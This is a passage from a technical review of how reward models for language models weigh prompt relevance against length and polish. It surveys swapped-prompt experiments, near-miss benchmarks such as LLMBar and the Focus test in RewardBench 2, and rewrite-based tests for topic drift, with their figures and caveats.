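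At each step, the method samples pairs and calculates their prompt-free gaps with the current reward model. It trains on pairs whose gaps are below a threshold and returns the others to the pool. A clustering algorithm separates recent gaps into small and large, and the threshold follows the boundary between them. The method returns each pair only a limited number of times, so it doesn't cycle through the same pairs forever.

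The researchers first tried this on two artificial datasets built from SHP, a collection of human preferences from Reddit. They trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model and tested it on RewardBench. In the first dataset, the chosen response was longer in 80% of pairs. With ordinary training, the model quickly learned to score longer responses higher, and its average accuracy was 50.6%. Prioritising pairs with small prompt-free gaps raised accuracy to 55.8%.

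The second dataset is closer to the remedy in the previous section, where the same two responses appear under different prompts with opposite preferences. For half of the SHP data, Mao and colleagues added a copy of each pair with the preference reversed. To justify the reversal, they added an instruction to the prompt asking for a response "as short as possible" if the originally preferred response was longer, and as long as possible otherwise.

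A reward model that used the prompts could fit both versions of each pair. Instead, ordinary training produced a strong preference, independent of the prompt, for the responses that people had originally rejected. Average accuracy was 46.4%, compared with 52.0% for a model trained on the original pairs alone. According to the researchers, the reversed pairs were easier to learn than the originals because length alone was enough to fit them. Data that makes the prompt necessary can evidently still lead a small model to learn a shortcut.

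Accuracy recovered to 51.6% with prioritisation. The researchers' plots show positive prompt-related gaps for both the original and the reversed pairs, which suggests that the model learned to use the added instructions. The benchmark result is weaker evidence for this, because the method favoured the original pairs during training and a model that had learned little from the reversed pairs could have scored about as well.

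For a more realistic test, Mao and colleagues trained two larger models on 300,000 pairs from a public preference dataset. The table gives RewardBench accuracy, averaged over three training runs.

| Starting model and training method | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, ordinary | 93% | 50% | 67% | 78% | 72% |
| Llama-3-8B, prioritised | 96% | 59% | 81% | 89% | 82% |
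| Mistral-7B, ordinary | 90% | 49% | 60% | 69% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B, prioritised | 94% | 56% | 69% | 81% | 75% |

The gains are large compared with the variation between runs, which was mostly one or two percentage points. Liu and colleagues' method, which adds responses from other prompts to the training data, averaged 77% with the Llama model and 70% with the Mistral model in the same comparison. In a further test on SHP, the choice of clustering algorithm and how fast the threshold moved made little difference.

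Better reward models also led to better responses. Mao and colleagues used reward models trained on SHP to pick the best of 32 responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's responses to those of a reference model, the win rate rose from 45.1% with ordinary reward training to 48.3% with prioritisation. After a correction for length, it rose from 35.8% to 44.7%. This larger gain suggests that the new reward model relied less on length.

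They also used the reward models to select preference pairs for direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on such pairs without reinforcement learning. The resulting policy's length-corrected win rate rose from 30.5% to 40.6%. On MT-Bench, its score rose from 7.83 to 8.44 for the first reply in a conversation and from 6.51 to 8.03 for the second.

The method may still help when rewards are not a simple sum. In a simulation, Mao and colleagues multiplied a score for fit by the length of the response, and their procedure split the resulting gaps as if the two parts had been added. The split was inaccurate, but most pairs in which the chosen response was shorter received smaller prompt-free gaps, so prioritising these pairs would still counteract the bias towards length.

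These results are good evidence that prioritisation improves reward models in general, but weaker evidence that it teaches them relevance. The Llama model gained most in safety and reasoning, and none of the benchmark results separately measures how the models score off-topic answers. A reduced preference for long answers could by itself explain much of the improvement.

### Single scores under swapped prompts

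Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how far a response's score falls under a wrong prompt, which gaps do not show. They tested six reward models with seven to eight billion parameters on responses to about 500 prompts from HelpSteer2, a dataset of human ratings. The models scored each response under its own prompt and under four random others. For a harder comparison, they had a language model write three related prompts for each original, each asking for something different.

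The table gives the average drop in score, measured in standard deviations of the original scores so that models with different scales can be compared. It also shows how often a response scored higher with its original prompt than with any of the four random prompts, which would happen 20% of the time by chance.

| Reward model | Trained on | Drop, random prompts | Own prompt highest | Drop, related prompts |
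|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Pairs | 3.16 | 99% | 2.16 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Pairs | 3.60 | 98% | 2.55 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | Pairs | 1.09 | 88% | 1.08 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Ratings | 3.65 | 99% | 1.90 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | Ratings | 3.25 | 99% | 2.16 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | Ratings | 3.37 | 94% | 1.77 |

All six models' scores depend on the prompt. In a statistical breakdown of the scores, the match between a response and its own prompt had the largest effect, 4 to 18 times that of the response itself. This is consistent with the stable gaps that Mao and colleagues found. QRM-Llama3-8B is not among the six models, and even a model that heavily penalised wrong prompts would show stable gaps if it penalised both responses equally.

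To test whether the drops arose because some prompts get higher scores than others for any response, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every response with the same polite, empty reply. The original prompt then scored higher than the four random ones only about as often as chance would predict, so the drops with real responses must come from how well those responses fit their prompts. With the related prompts, two models still favoured the original prompt somewhat when given the empty reply, so part of their drop in the last column has another cause.

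They also tried replacing the prompt with one fixed instruction, such as "Please respond." On HelpSteer, an earlier dataset, they compared each reward model's average score for the responses to a prompt with the average human rating. The correlation across prompts was between 0.40 and 0.58 with the real prompts, and between −0.03 and 0.15 with the fixed instruction. Without the real prompts, the average scores barely indicated which prompts had received good answers. The fixed instruction may also be unlike the models' training inputs, which could explain some of the drop.

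Small formatting details can distort such measurements. Many models use a special marker at the end of a response. Leaving it out reduced the drop in score under random prompts by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations in four of the five models that use one. A developer who made this mistake might wrongly conclude that a reward model hardly used the prompt.

Accuracy on preference pairs does not predict how far a reward model's scores will drop when the prompt is replaced with a random one. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on the same 6,667 pairs of responses. Scores dropped by about 2.8 standard deviations in models trained to predict each response's human rating and by about 2.0 in models trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, although both kinds ordered about 75% of unseen pairs correctly. The two kinds also differed in other training settings, so the loss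 function may not be the only cause of the difference.

Random prompts are an easy test because they pair each response with an unrelated question. Related prompts produce mismatches closer to the mistakes that users see, and five of the six models penalised these less. The Tulu model penalised both kinds of mismatch about equally, but its penalty was the smallest of the six for each kind.

Whether a penalty is large enough depends on how much better the off-topic response is in other ways. Scores vary less among responses to the same prompt than across the whole set, because 64% of the variance in the Tulu model's scores lies between prompts. If differences between scores are normally distributed, about one in five pairs of ordinary responses to the same prompt differ by more than the Tulu model's penalty of 1.08 for a response to a related prompt. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the figure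 is about one in forty. These rough estimates assume the same penalty for every response, and an especially polished answer could have a bigger advantage than ordinary responses have over each other.

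## Testing with good answers to the wrong question

Swapping prompts shows how much a score depends on the question, but users only see which answer scores highest. A near-miss test checks the ranking directly. The developer slightly changes a real prompt and has a capable language model answer the changed version. The reward model then scores this answer and one written for the original prompt, treating both as responses to the original. The reward model passes if it gives the answer written for the original prompt the higher score.

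### Building an item

The table shows an invented test item with one good answer and three near-misses. The prompt is again "How often should I water a basil plant on my kitchen windowsill?"

| Prompt behind the answer | Answer |
|---|---|
| The user's own | "When the top of the soil is dry. Every 2 or 3 days probably." |
| How much light does a basil plant on my kitchen windowsill need? | "Basil thrives in bright light. Choose a windowsill with at least six hours of sun a day, and turn the pot each week so that the plant grows evenly." |
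| How often should I feed a basil plant on my kitchen windowsill? | "Feed your basil every four weeks with a balanced liquid fertiliser, diluted to half strength to protect the flavour of the leaves." |
| How can I tell if I have overwatered a basil plant? | "Yellow leaves, limp stems and a sour smell from the soil are the classic signs. Let the pot dry out before you water it again." |

The reward model receives only the user's prompt and the answers. The fertiliser answer is probably the hardest to reject because it gives a frequency, as the user asked, but for the wrong task.

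The size of the change matters. If the changed prompt were "How regularly does basil on a windowsill need water?", its answer would also suit the original, and the test would penalise a reward model for a reasonable choice. If the changed prompt were about passports, almost any reward model would pass the test.

The developer also has to choose which model writes each answer. If one model writes them all, the test mostly measures whether the scorer can detect that an answer doesn't match the question. If a weak model writes the relevant answer and a strong model writes the mismatched ones, the scorer also has to give relevance more weight than polish to pass.

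### Near-misses of similar quality

In *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) built an early test of this kind, called Contrast Instructions. They searched four existing datasets for pairs of prompts with an embedding similarity between 0.75 and 0.9, out of a maximum of 1. The lower limit kept the prompts similar, and the upper limit was meant to exclude prompts with the same meaning. One pair asks for the primary colours in subtractive and in additive colour models. The right answers are cyan, magenta and yellow for the first, and red, green and blue for the second.

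Each prompt came with a response that people had preferred, so neither response was systematically more polished. The researchers trained reward models on each dataset with the usual loss, starting from the language model LLaMA-7B. On average, these models scored a prompt's own response above the other response 53.6% of the time (guessing would score 50%). Three of the researchers judged a random sample of 100 items, and their majority vote was right 82.8% of the time.

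The reward models reached 60.1% on paraphrasing tweets and 56.4% on translation, but only 50.1% on answering questions and 47.7% on summarising. Some pairs were probably too similar to have a clear answer. In one, both tweets report that EJ Manuel is the first quarterback picked in the American football draft, so a paraphrase of either would nearly fit the other. Pairs like this may explain some of the human errors.

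Shen and colleagues also kept the response fixed and checked whether it scored higher with its own prompt than with the similar prompt. The reward models' accuracy was 49.4%, compared with 81.7% for people. This is weaker evidence of a fault, because ordinary training does not make scores for different prompts comparable.

The researchers tried two remedies. The first changes the training data. A program makes five variants of each training example by replacing words in the responses with synonyms, and one of the more extreme variants replaces the original. The second, applied after training, averages a response's score with the scores of very similar examples from the training data, giving closer examples more weight. Together, the remedies raised accuracy from 53.6% to 57.3%. The small gain is unsurprising, since neither remedy shows the model a good answer that is wrong for its prompt.

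Training on pairs in the same format as the test raised accuracy more, to 64.2%, though Shen and colleagues call this comparison unfair because the model had been trained on that format. Accuracy on ordinary preference pairs barely changed, from 75.6% to 76.6%. A developer who checked only ordinary pairs would have missed most of the improvement, and could just as easily miss a decline.

The researchers then trained two chatbots with RLHF on questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. One used an ordinary reward model and the other used one trained on contrasting pairs. Human raters judged their answers to 500 questions:

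| Reward model | Relevance | Usefulness | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.4% | 50.9% | 49.1% |
| Trained on contrasting pairs | 92.2% | 57.8% | 50.0% |

Relevance did not improve, but the raters used a loose definition of it. They counted an answer as relevant if it was on the same topic as the question, but as useful only if it addressed the question directly. The advice about light would probably count as relevant to the watering question but not as useful. Some of the gain in usefulness may therefore be a gain in relevance as this reference defines it. Shen and colleagues also observed that the first chatbot's answers tended to become less useful as they went on, and that the second chatbot had less of this problem.

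### When the wrong answer is more attractive

Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) introduced LLMBar, a benchmark of 419 pairs of responses, in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*. In 319 of the pairs, which they call adversarial, the worse response is meant to look better.

The largest adversarial group has 134 pairs. For each prompt, the researchers found the most similar prompt in the same dataset, up to a set limit on similarity. The right response is a fairly weak model's answer to the original prompt, and the wrong one is the dataset's answer to the similar prompt, written by a stronger model or a person. For example, one prompt asks for the surface area of a cube with sides of length 4. The right response is just "96", while the wrong one explains the general formula in two clear sentences but never calculates the area.

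For another 92 pairs, GPT-4 wrote a similar prompt and ChatGPT answered it. In one pair, the user asks what "smaller fish to fry" means, and the wrong response gives a good explanation of the familiar idiom "bigger fish to fry".

Some of the other 93 adversarial pairs use deliberately unhelpful responses from GPT-4, and the researchers made the rest by hand. In one handmade pair, the user asks what happened in Catalonia on October 1, 2017. The right response says in one short sentence that there was an independence referendum. The wrong response is a long paragraph about Catalonia's culture, economy and independence movement that never mentions the referendum.

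ChatGPT then judged each automatically generated candidate pair eight times, using four sets of judging instructions, each with the responses in both orders. If most of its verdicts were right, the researchers discarded the pair as too easy. They checked the remaining pairs by hand and corrected some of them, including the one in which the weak model had given the cube's area as 144. Two researchers who had not built the pairs agreed on 57 of 60 adversarial examples.

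The table gives accuracy on LLMBar's 100 ordinary pairs and on the two groups of near-misses. Guessing would achieve 50%.

| Scorer | Ordinary pairs | Similar prompt from a dataset | Similar prompt by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on human labels | 70.0% | 38.1% | 30.4% |
| Reward model trained on language models' labels | 68.0% | 17.9% | 20.7% |
| GPT-4 as judge, basic instructions | 93.5% | 64.2% | 76.6% |
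| GPT-4 as judge, improved instructions | 96.0% | 85.4% | 89.7% |

Both reward models scored below chance on near-misses, so they were not simply ignoring relevance and choosing at random. Something about the wrong responses led the models to score them higher, most likely the polish the researchers had given them.

The researchers kept the pairs that ChatGPT had judged wrongly, so these percentages do not measure how often off-topic answers win in normal use. A reward model with preferences similar to ChatGPT's will score especially low on these pairs. This may be why the model trained on language models' labels scored lower than the one trained on human labels.

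Zeng and colleagues raised GPT-4's accuracy on the first group of near-misses from 64.2% to 78.7% just by telling it to consider first whether a response carries out the instruction, and only then the response's accuracy, level of detail and other qualities. The improved version in the table also had GPT-4 write up to three questions about what a good response should contain, and produce its own answer for comparison. When the researchers kept the same rules but also asked GPT-4 to explain its reasoning before choosing, its accuracy fell from 78.7% to 75.0%. They noticed that the explanations often favoured the more polished response.

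### The same pairs in RewardBench

*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, whose Chat-Hard category includes all of LLMBar. The other 37 of the category's 456 pairs come from MT-Bench and compare responses with similar ratings. Near-misses make up about half of Chat-Hard, so its overall score can hide how well a reward model handles them.

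| Scorer | Chat-Hard overall | Ordinary LLMBar pairs | Similar prompt from a dataset | Similar prompt by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 76.8% | 93.0% | 67.9% | 77.2% |
| UltraRM-13B | 58.6% | 85.0% | 48.5% | 43.5% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-13B | 58.3% | 75.0% | 71.6% | 25.0% |
| Starling-RM-34B | 57.2% | 91.0% | 31.3% | 39.1% |

The last three have almost the same overall score, but their accuracy on near-misses from a dataset ranges from 31.3% to 71.6%. Starling-RM-34B also ordered 96.9% of the easier Chat pairs correctly, so here too the Chat result did not reveal the model's weakness on near-misses.

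Tulu-2-DPO-13B, a chat model trained with direct preference optimisation, did well on one kind of near-miss and very badly on the other. Its score for a response is based on how much that training raised the response's probability. The two groups differ both in how close the prompts are and in which models wrote the answers, so it is unclear which difference caused the problem. Whatever the cause, a reliable test needs more than one method of making near-misses.

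Lambert and colleagues suggest that these pairs are hard because both answers can be written in a similar style and differ only slightly in subject. That can't fully explain Starling-RM-34B's score, because a model that couldn't detect the difference in subject would score about 50%, unless something else made it prefer the wrong answers.

ArmoRM-Llama3-8B was the best reward model on Chat-Hard at the time. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's swapped-prompt tests, its scores fell by an average of 1.90 standard deviations when a related prompt replaced the original. It still chose the wrong answer in about a third of the LLMBar pairs built from similar prompts in a dataset. A reward model can apparently penalise near-misses substantially and still prefer some of them to a right answer that is plainly written.

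### RewardBench 2 and its Focus test

The Focus test in RewardBench 2 adapts LLMBar's method to 495 prompts from real users. Malik and colleagues had a language model slightly change each prompt, then used the changed versions to produce three off-topic responses. A fourth response answers the original prompt, and a reward model choosing at random would pick it 25% of the time. The responses came from a pool of eight models, including GPT-4o and several sizes of Llama and Qwen.

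Scores are much higher than on the earlier tests. The table also includes results for precise instructions, for comparison.

| Scorer | Type | Focus | Precise instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 98.4% | 66.3% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | Reward model | 97.6% | 45.0% |
| LMUnit-llama3.1-70b | Judge trained for evaluation | 97.0% | 48.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | General judge | 92.1% | 54.4% |
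| Claude Opus 4 | General judge | 86.2% | 41.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | General judge | 84.1% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General judge | 80.5% | 61.9% |

All of these scores date from 2025, and later Claude and Gemini models may do better. *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a newer judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which chose the right response in 88.6% of Focus items with basic instructions and 92.3% with a written guide to judging. These figures exclude 100 items set aside to develop the guide, so they are not exactly comparable with the table. Even so, an eight-billion-parameter reward model from 2025 still scores well above DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

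### Why some reward models beat general judges

A lack of general ability probably doesn't explain the judges' lower scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash is smaller and cheaper than Gemini 2.5 Pro but scored higher on Focus, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat the newer Claude Opus 4.

One possible cause is how judges give ratings. Malik and colleagues tried two methods with each judge and reported the better result. In one, the judge saw all four responses and picked the best. In the other, it rated each response separately from 1 to 10, and often gave several responses the same rating. If the good response tied with one other for the highest rating, the judge received half a point. A judge that never rated an off-topic response above the good one, but tied in this way on 39% of items, would score 80.5%, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reward models rarely produce ties because their scores can take many more values.

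Ties cannot explain all the errors, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash picked one of the four responses and was still wrong on 11% of items. Its instructions account for some of these errors. To write the guide, Yue and colleagues had a language model propose several procedures for judging, tested them on the 100 examples, kept the best and added more detailed principles. The guide raised accuracy on Focus by 3.7 percentage points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, by 6.2 for Qwen3-8B and by 10.3 for Qwen3-4B. Writing new criteria for every prompt slightly lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy, to 87.4%. Those criteria came from the prompt alone, and Yue and colleagues found that such criteria often miss the differences between the responses.

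Training data probably matters more. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on two collections of preference pairs, using the same starting models for both. Tulu has 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o, and Skywork has 80,000 pairs selected from existing datasets. The table gives the Focus accuracy of the best model for each combination of starting model and collection.

| Starting model | Tulu pairs | Skywork pairs | Both |
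|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B SFT | 71.3% | 93.7% | 88.9% |
| Llama 8B Instruct | 76.2% | 92.3% | 90.7% |
| Qwen 7B Instruct | 76.0% | 83.4% | 81.4% |

The smaller collection gave better results every time, and adding the Tulu pairs to it lowered accuracy. A larger model did not make up for the difference. A 70-billion-parameter Tulu model trained on the Tulu pairs reached only 63.2%, below every general judge in the earlier table.

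Reward models are better than judges at this task when their training data helps them detect mismatches, but not in general. The Skywork pairs evidently do this more effectively than the Tulu pairs, though the experiment does not show which Skywork pairs made the difference. The Tulu pairs may have been less effective because GPT-4o's labels passed on a judge's weaknesses, or because the collection contains few off-topic responses. With the Tulu 8B starting model, however, the Skywork pairs gave a lower score on factual accuracy than the Tulu pairs, 62.9% compared with 74.3%.

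LMUnit fits this explanation. RewardBench 2 classes it as a judge, but Contextual AI trained it specifically to evaluate responses, and it scored about as well on Focus as the best reward models.

### Why precise instructions remain difficult

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B fails about one in three items on precise instructions, but fewer than one in fifty on Focus. Much of this gap comes from how the researchers built the precise-instruction items. They added a constraint to each of 160 prompts and used a program to check which responses satisfied it. All four responses to a prompt came from the same model to keep their general quality similar.

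In one item, the user asks for the root meaning of "politics", with an emoji at the end of every sentence. All four responses correctly trace the word to the Greek "politikos", but only one has an emoji after every sentence. The scorer has to check each sentence, because a general impression of topic and quality won't identify the right response. A reward model has to do this in one pass over the text, without writing down any intermediate steps.

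The choice of training data made little difference to accuracy on precise instructions. With the Tulu 8B starting model, switching from the Tulu to the Skywork pairs raised it by only 2 percentage points, or about three items, while Focus accuracy rose by 22 points.

An explicit procedure helped much more. Yue and colleagues' guide raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score on precise instructions from 45.0% to 76.1%, although only 60 prompts remained for this test. The same approach had added less than 4 points on Focus. A developer who needs both could therefore use a reward model to check relevance and a program or a well-instructed judge to check exact constraints.

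### Could a scorer pass without seeing the prompt?

Malik and colleagues checked their method for building Focus items but did not check every item. They thought filtering was unnecessary because the changed prompts would make the rejected responses wrong. This leaves two possible problems, which would push scores in opposite directions.

Some rejected responses may be acceptable answers, which would lower scores. During the construction of LLMBar, for example, GPT-4 turned the question "Why do we feel remorse when we perceive our actions as being immoral?" into one about why we feel guilt over unethical behaviour. Almost any answer to one would also answer the other. Zeng and colleagues could catch such cases because they read every pair.

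Probably few items in Focus contain a rejected response as good as the chosen one. If 5% did, a scorer that judged only relevance and quality would get about half of those wrong, so it would score about 97.5% even if it made no other mistakes. A score of 98.4% would then be hard to explain unless the scorer could also tell the responses apart in some other way.

The second problem, which would raise scores, is that the rejected responses might share some feature that lets a reward model identify them without the prompt. For example, a language model's rewritten prompts may be tidier or more specific than the originals, and the answers may reflect this. When Malik and colleagues built their factual accuracy test, they found that reward models had less trouble with errors that a model had been instructed to make than with errors that had arisen naturally, which suggests that reward models may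 be good at recognising artificially produced bad answers.

A judge that sees all four responses together could also guess that the right one is the one most similar to the others. The three changed prompts all started from the same original, so the good answer may resemble each of the other responses more than they resemble one another. In the basil item, the watering answer overlaps with both the advice about overwatering and the advice about how often to feed the plant. Most reward models score each response separately, so they can't use this clue.

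Running the test with the prompts removed would show directly whether a reward model can pick the correct answer from the responses alone. Accuracy far above 25% would mean that it can. Malik and colleagues do not report results from this test.

The swapped-prompt measurements in the previous section offer an indirect check. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski changed only the prompts, so clues in the responses could not have caused the drops in score. By the earlier estimate, about one in forty pairs of ordinary responses differ by more than Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B's penalty for a related prompt. The off-topic response would score higher in half of those pairs, or one in eighty overall. Each Focus item has three off-topic responses, so the model should fail at most about 3 items in 80 and score at least 96%, and its actual Focus score is 96.4%.

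The same calculation for the Tulu reward model in those measurements gives at least 70%. Malik and colleagues did not list a Focus score for that model, but the reward models they trained on the Tulu pairs, starting from three Tulu 8B models, scored between 71% and 73%. The agreement must be partly luck, since the estimates are rough and use different prompts, but it suggests that reward models score high on Focus mostly by comparing responses with the prompt.

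### Writing prompts to fit the responses

Pairing the same responses with different prompts, as suggested earlier for training data, also works for benchmarks. In the basil item, the fertiliser answer should score highest when the user asks how often to feed the plant, and the light answer should score highest when the user asks about light. A scorer that ignores the prompt ranks the same answer first for all four prompts, so it is right for only one of them and scores exactly 25%.

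*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) is a benchmark built this way, although it tests style instead of topic. For each of 1,097 starting prompts, language models wrote four responses that differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Another model then read all four and wrote a new prompt for each one, describing a situation in which that response would be the best choice. With two paraphrases of each new prompt, the benchmark has 13,164 prompts in total.

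One set of responses defines armed robbery. A short, very formal response answers a request for a precise legal definition, while a long, casual one answers a request to explain the term to teenagers at a safety workshop. Both responses are on topic for either prompt, but only one suits the user's purpose.

Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B picked the right response 49.2% of the time, roughly half its score on Focus. Guessing would score 25% on both tests. The best of the 24 scorers, a much larger Qwen model acting as a judge, scored 49.3%. When comparing two responses at a time, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which scored highest on Focus, was right 68.0% of the time.

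The reward models were clearly using the prompts, since they did much better than chance, but they used them inconsistently. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, all three wordings of a prompt produced the same ranking of the four responses only 58% of the time. For the larger Qwen judge, the figure was 16%.

Low scores on RMGAP show that a reward model can be very good at matching subjects and much worse at matching the manner of an answer to its purpose. They do not show that reward models favour answers about the wrong subject. The benchmark may contain some unclear items, because language models wrote all the responses and final prompts and did most of the checking, while people inspected a random 20%. Zhou and Li acknowledge that text from real users might lead to different rankings.

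The same method would work for relevance. A developer could take four answers about different aspects of basil, write a prompt for each, and test every answer under every prompt. The answers would still differ in topic, as they do in Focus, but a reward model could not pass without using the prompt.

### What a score near 100% leaves open

A score of 98.4% on 495 items means about 8 mistakes, and URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B's 97.6% means about 12. With so few mistakes, a different sample of prompts could easily reverse the two models' order. Focus can still identify reward models that handle near-misses badly, such as those trained on the Tulu pairs, but it can no longer reliably rank the best ones.

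A high Focus score is also weak evidence that a policy's answers will improve. Across 113 reward models, Focus scores correlated less with best-of-N performance on standard tasks than most of the benchmark's other scores did. Malik and colleagues point out that those tasks do not directly test whether answers stay on topic, so the weaker correlation is not evidence that Focus measures something useless. The experiment did not measure whether reward models with higher Focus scores led to more relevant answers.

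The biggest gap in Focus is that it does not deliberately make off-topic responses better written than good ones. Both come from capable models, so the good response rarely has a large disadvantage to overcome, and a reward model can pass by penalising the wrong subject only modestly. The watering answer in the basil item is short and slightly clumsy, so it would win only if the reward model penalised its rivals more heavily. LLMBar includes this kind of disadvantage, and ArmoRM-Llama3-8B's results there show how much harder it makes the task. A developer has to vary polish and relevance separately to find out whether today's best reward models would choose the plain answer.

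## Testing whether polish hides drift

One way to vary polish and relevance separately is to have a language model rewrite an answer so that only one of them changes. If the reward also changes, that property is presumably the cause. But language models seldom change only what they are told to change. A model that lengthens an answer may also correct its grammar or add a compliment, and those changes will affect the reward too.

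### Why one rewrite is not enough

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, used film reviews to demonstrate the problem. They wanted to measure the effect of starting a review with a vowel, which should be close to zero. They added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel and left the others alone. When they told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to rewrite each review and change only whether it started with a vowel or a consonant, it also corrected the typos.

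One review began "It wsa great" and had a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to avoid starting with a vowel, and the new version began "Great to see" and scored −5.6. The 2-point difference comes from the corrected spelling, but comparing the two versions would attribute it to the opening vowel. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o rewrite its own version to start with a vowel again. The result began "It was great" and also scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewritten versions shows no effect from the opening vowel, because both contain GPT-4o's incidental changes, such as the corrected spelling.

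RATE applies this to a whole dataset and never compares an original with a rewrite:

effect = average of ( reward of the rewritten version with the property − reward of the rewritten version without it ).

As the researchers misspelt more words, the estimate from single rewrites moved further below zero, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed close to zero.

Reber and colleagues prove that the method is right on average if the rewriter's unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and affect the reward equally whether or not the answer has the property. Both assumptions are doubtful for drift. A model told to wander from the subject may add rhetorical flourishes that it would leave out when told to stay on topic, and a reward model may reward polish more when the answer is relevant. No objective measure shows whether a rewrite changed the right thing, so someone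 also has to read the rewrites.

When Reber and colleagues compared longer with shorter answers in existing datasets, several well-known reward models seemed to favour length strongly. The measured effect of length was much smaller with double rewriting. Some of the apparent length bias may therefore arise because the longer answers in those datasets are also better in other ways.

### Lengthened answers with and without drift

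Lu and colleagues used instructions in the style of RATE to test for drift. They started from the chosen response in each preference pair and produced three versions:

- a longer version that keeps the same facts, opinion and topic;
- a short version, made by condensing the longer one;
- a longer version of the original that strays slightly from the question but stays polite and fluent.

The paper compared ordinary reward models with ones trained with an added signal based on how well a decoder could recover the question from the answer. The table gives the accuracy figures.

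| Reward model | On-topic against drifting, both long | Long against short, both on topic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 9 billion parameters | 50.0% | 24.6% |
| Modified, 9 billion | 64.2% | 48.0% |
| Ordinary, 2 billion | 39.8% | 29.8% |
| Modified, 2 billion | 56.4% | 48.2% |

The larger ordinary model was at chance on drift, and the smaller one did worse, preferring the drifting version about 60% of the time.

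The paper never defines accuracy. In the drift comparison, the context makes clear that the model is right when it scores the on-topic version higher. The length comparison is ambiguous. If 24.6% is the share of pairs in which the long version won, the ordinary model scored the short version higher about three times in four. However, the paper describes this comparison as a test for favouring long answers and marks higher figures as better. That fits the opposite reading, in which the short version won only 24.6% of the time. On either reading, the modified models scored the long and short versions higher almost equally often.

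Both readings are plausible, because reward models differ in this respect. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on school mathematics problems. Each model compared an incorrect solution with a correct one, which was either concise (about 170 words) or verbose (about 480). An older model chose the correct solution more often when it was verbose, while several newer models, trained on data curated to remove a preference for length, chose it less often.

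The number of pairs is also unclear. Lu and colleagues describe a set of 300, with 100 each for helpfulness, mathematics and safety, but they report results only for helpfulness. A hundred pairs would give whole percentages, and 300 could not give the reported 24.6% or 64.2%. All eight percentages are multiples of 0.2, as 500 comparisons would produce.

The paper gives no margins of error, but they can be estimated. The 95% interval around 50.0% runs from about 40% to 60% with 100 pairs, and from about 46% to 54% with 500. If the two models' errors are independent, the modified model's advantage of 14.2 percentage points has a margin of error of about 14 points with 100 pairs and 6 points with 500, so it is convincing only if 500 is the correct number of pairs. The figures also come from each model's best training epoch, which would inflate the results if the researchers chose that epoch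 using this same test.

### Why the result is so far from the near-miss scores

Even the widest of these intervals is far below the 98%-plus scores of the best reward models on Focus, the near-miss test in RewardBench 2. Several differences between the tests could explain the gap.

The drift may have been too mild. Lu and colleagues print one full example, for the question "Why are the Kardashians so famous?" The on-topic version covers the family's television show, careers and brands. The drifting version covers the show and careers too, but adds remarks on celebrity culture and social media and ends with a question about what all this shows about our values. Without these additions, it would still answer the question about as well. By the earlier test for telling padding from drift, this answer is padded and has not really drifted. A rejected answer in Focus responds to a different question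 altogether, which is a much more serious fault.

Length is another difference. In the same example, the short version has about 110 words, the on-topic long version 165 and the drifting version 240. If the other drifting versions were longer too, the drift comparison was partly a test of length, and its meaning depends on how the ambiguous length figures should be read:

- If the ordinary model favoured long answers, the drifting version had an unfair advantage. The modified model may then have improved partly because it no longer favoured length.
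- If the ordinary model favoured short answers, the on-topic version had the advantage and still won only half the time. Something else about the drifting version must have attracted the model, such as its livelier style.

A little evidence supports the first possibility. When the nine-billion-parameter models each chose the best of eight responses to a prompt, the ordinary model's choices averaged 1,667 characters and the modified model's 1,611.

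The reward model's training probably also matters. Lu and colleagues trained theirs on 70,000 pairs drawn at random from a public collection, and it scored poorly on Chat-Hard, so it was not among the better models even on older tests. Changing the training data can move a model's Focus score by more than 20 percentage points. Size may matter too, since the two-billion-parameter model did worse on drift, and Focus scores in the *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) series rise from 79% at 0.6 billion parameters to about 96% at four and eight billion. Lu and colleagues did not run their drift test on any of these stronger models, so a modern reward model might pass easily.

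Finally, some of the rewrites may have been faulty. The paper reports no check that the drifting versions drifted or that the others stayed on topic. If a third of the drifting versions were just as relevant as their partners, a perfect scorer would get half of those pairs right by chance and score only 83% overall.

Mild drift and unequal length are the most likely explanations, because both appear in the printed example. If they are correct, the 50% result is good evidence that an ordinary reward model may not penalise tangents in an otherwise adequate answer, but weak evidence that it would accept an answer that never addresses the question.

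### Crossing style with correctness

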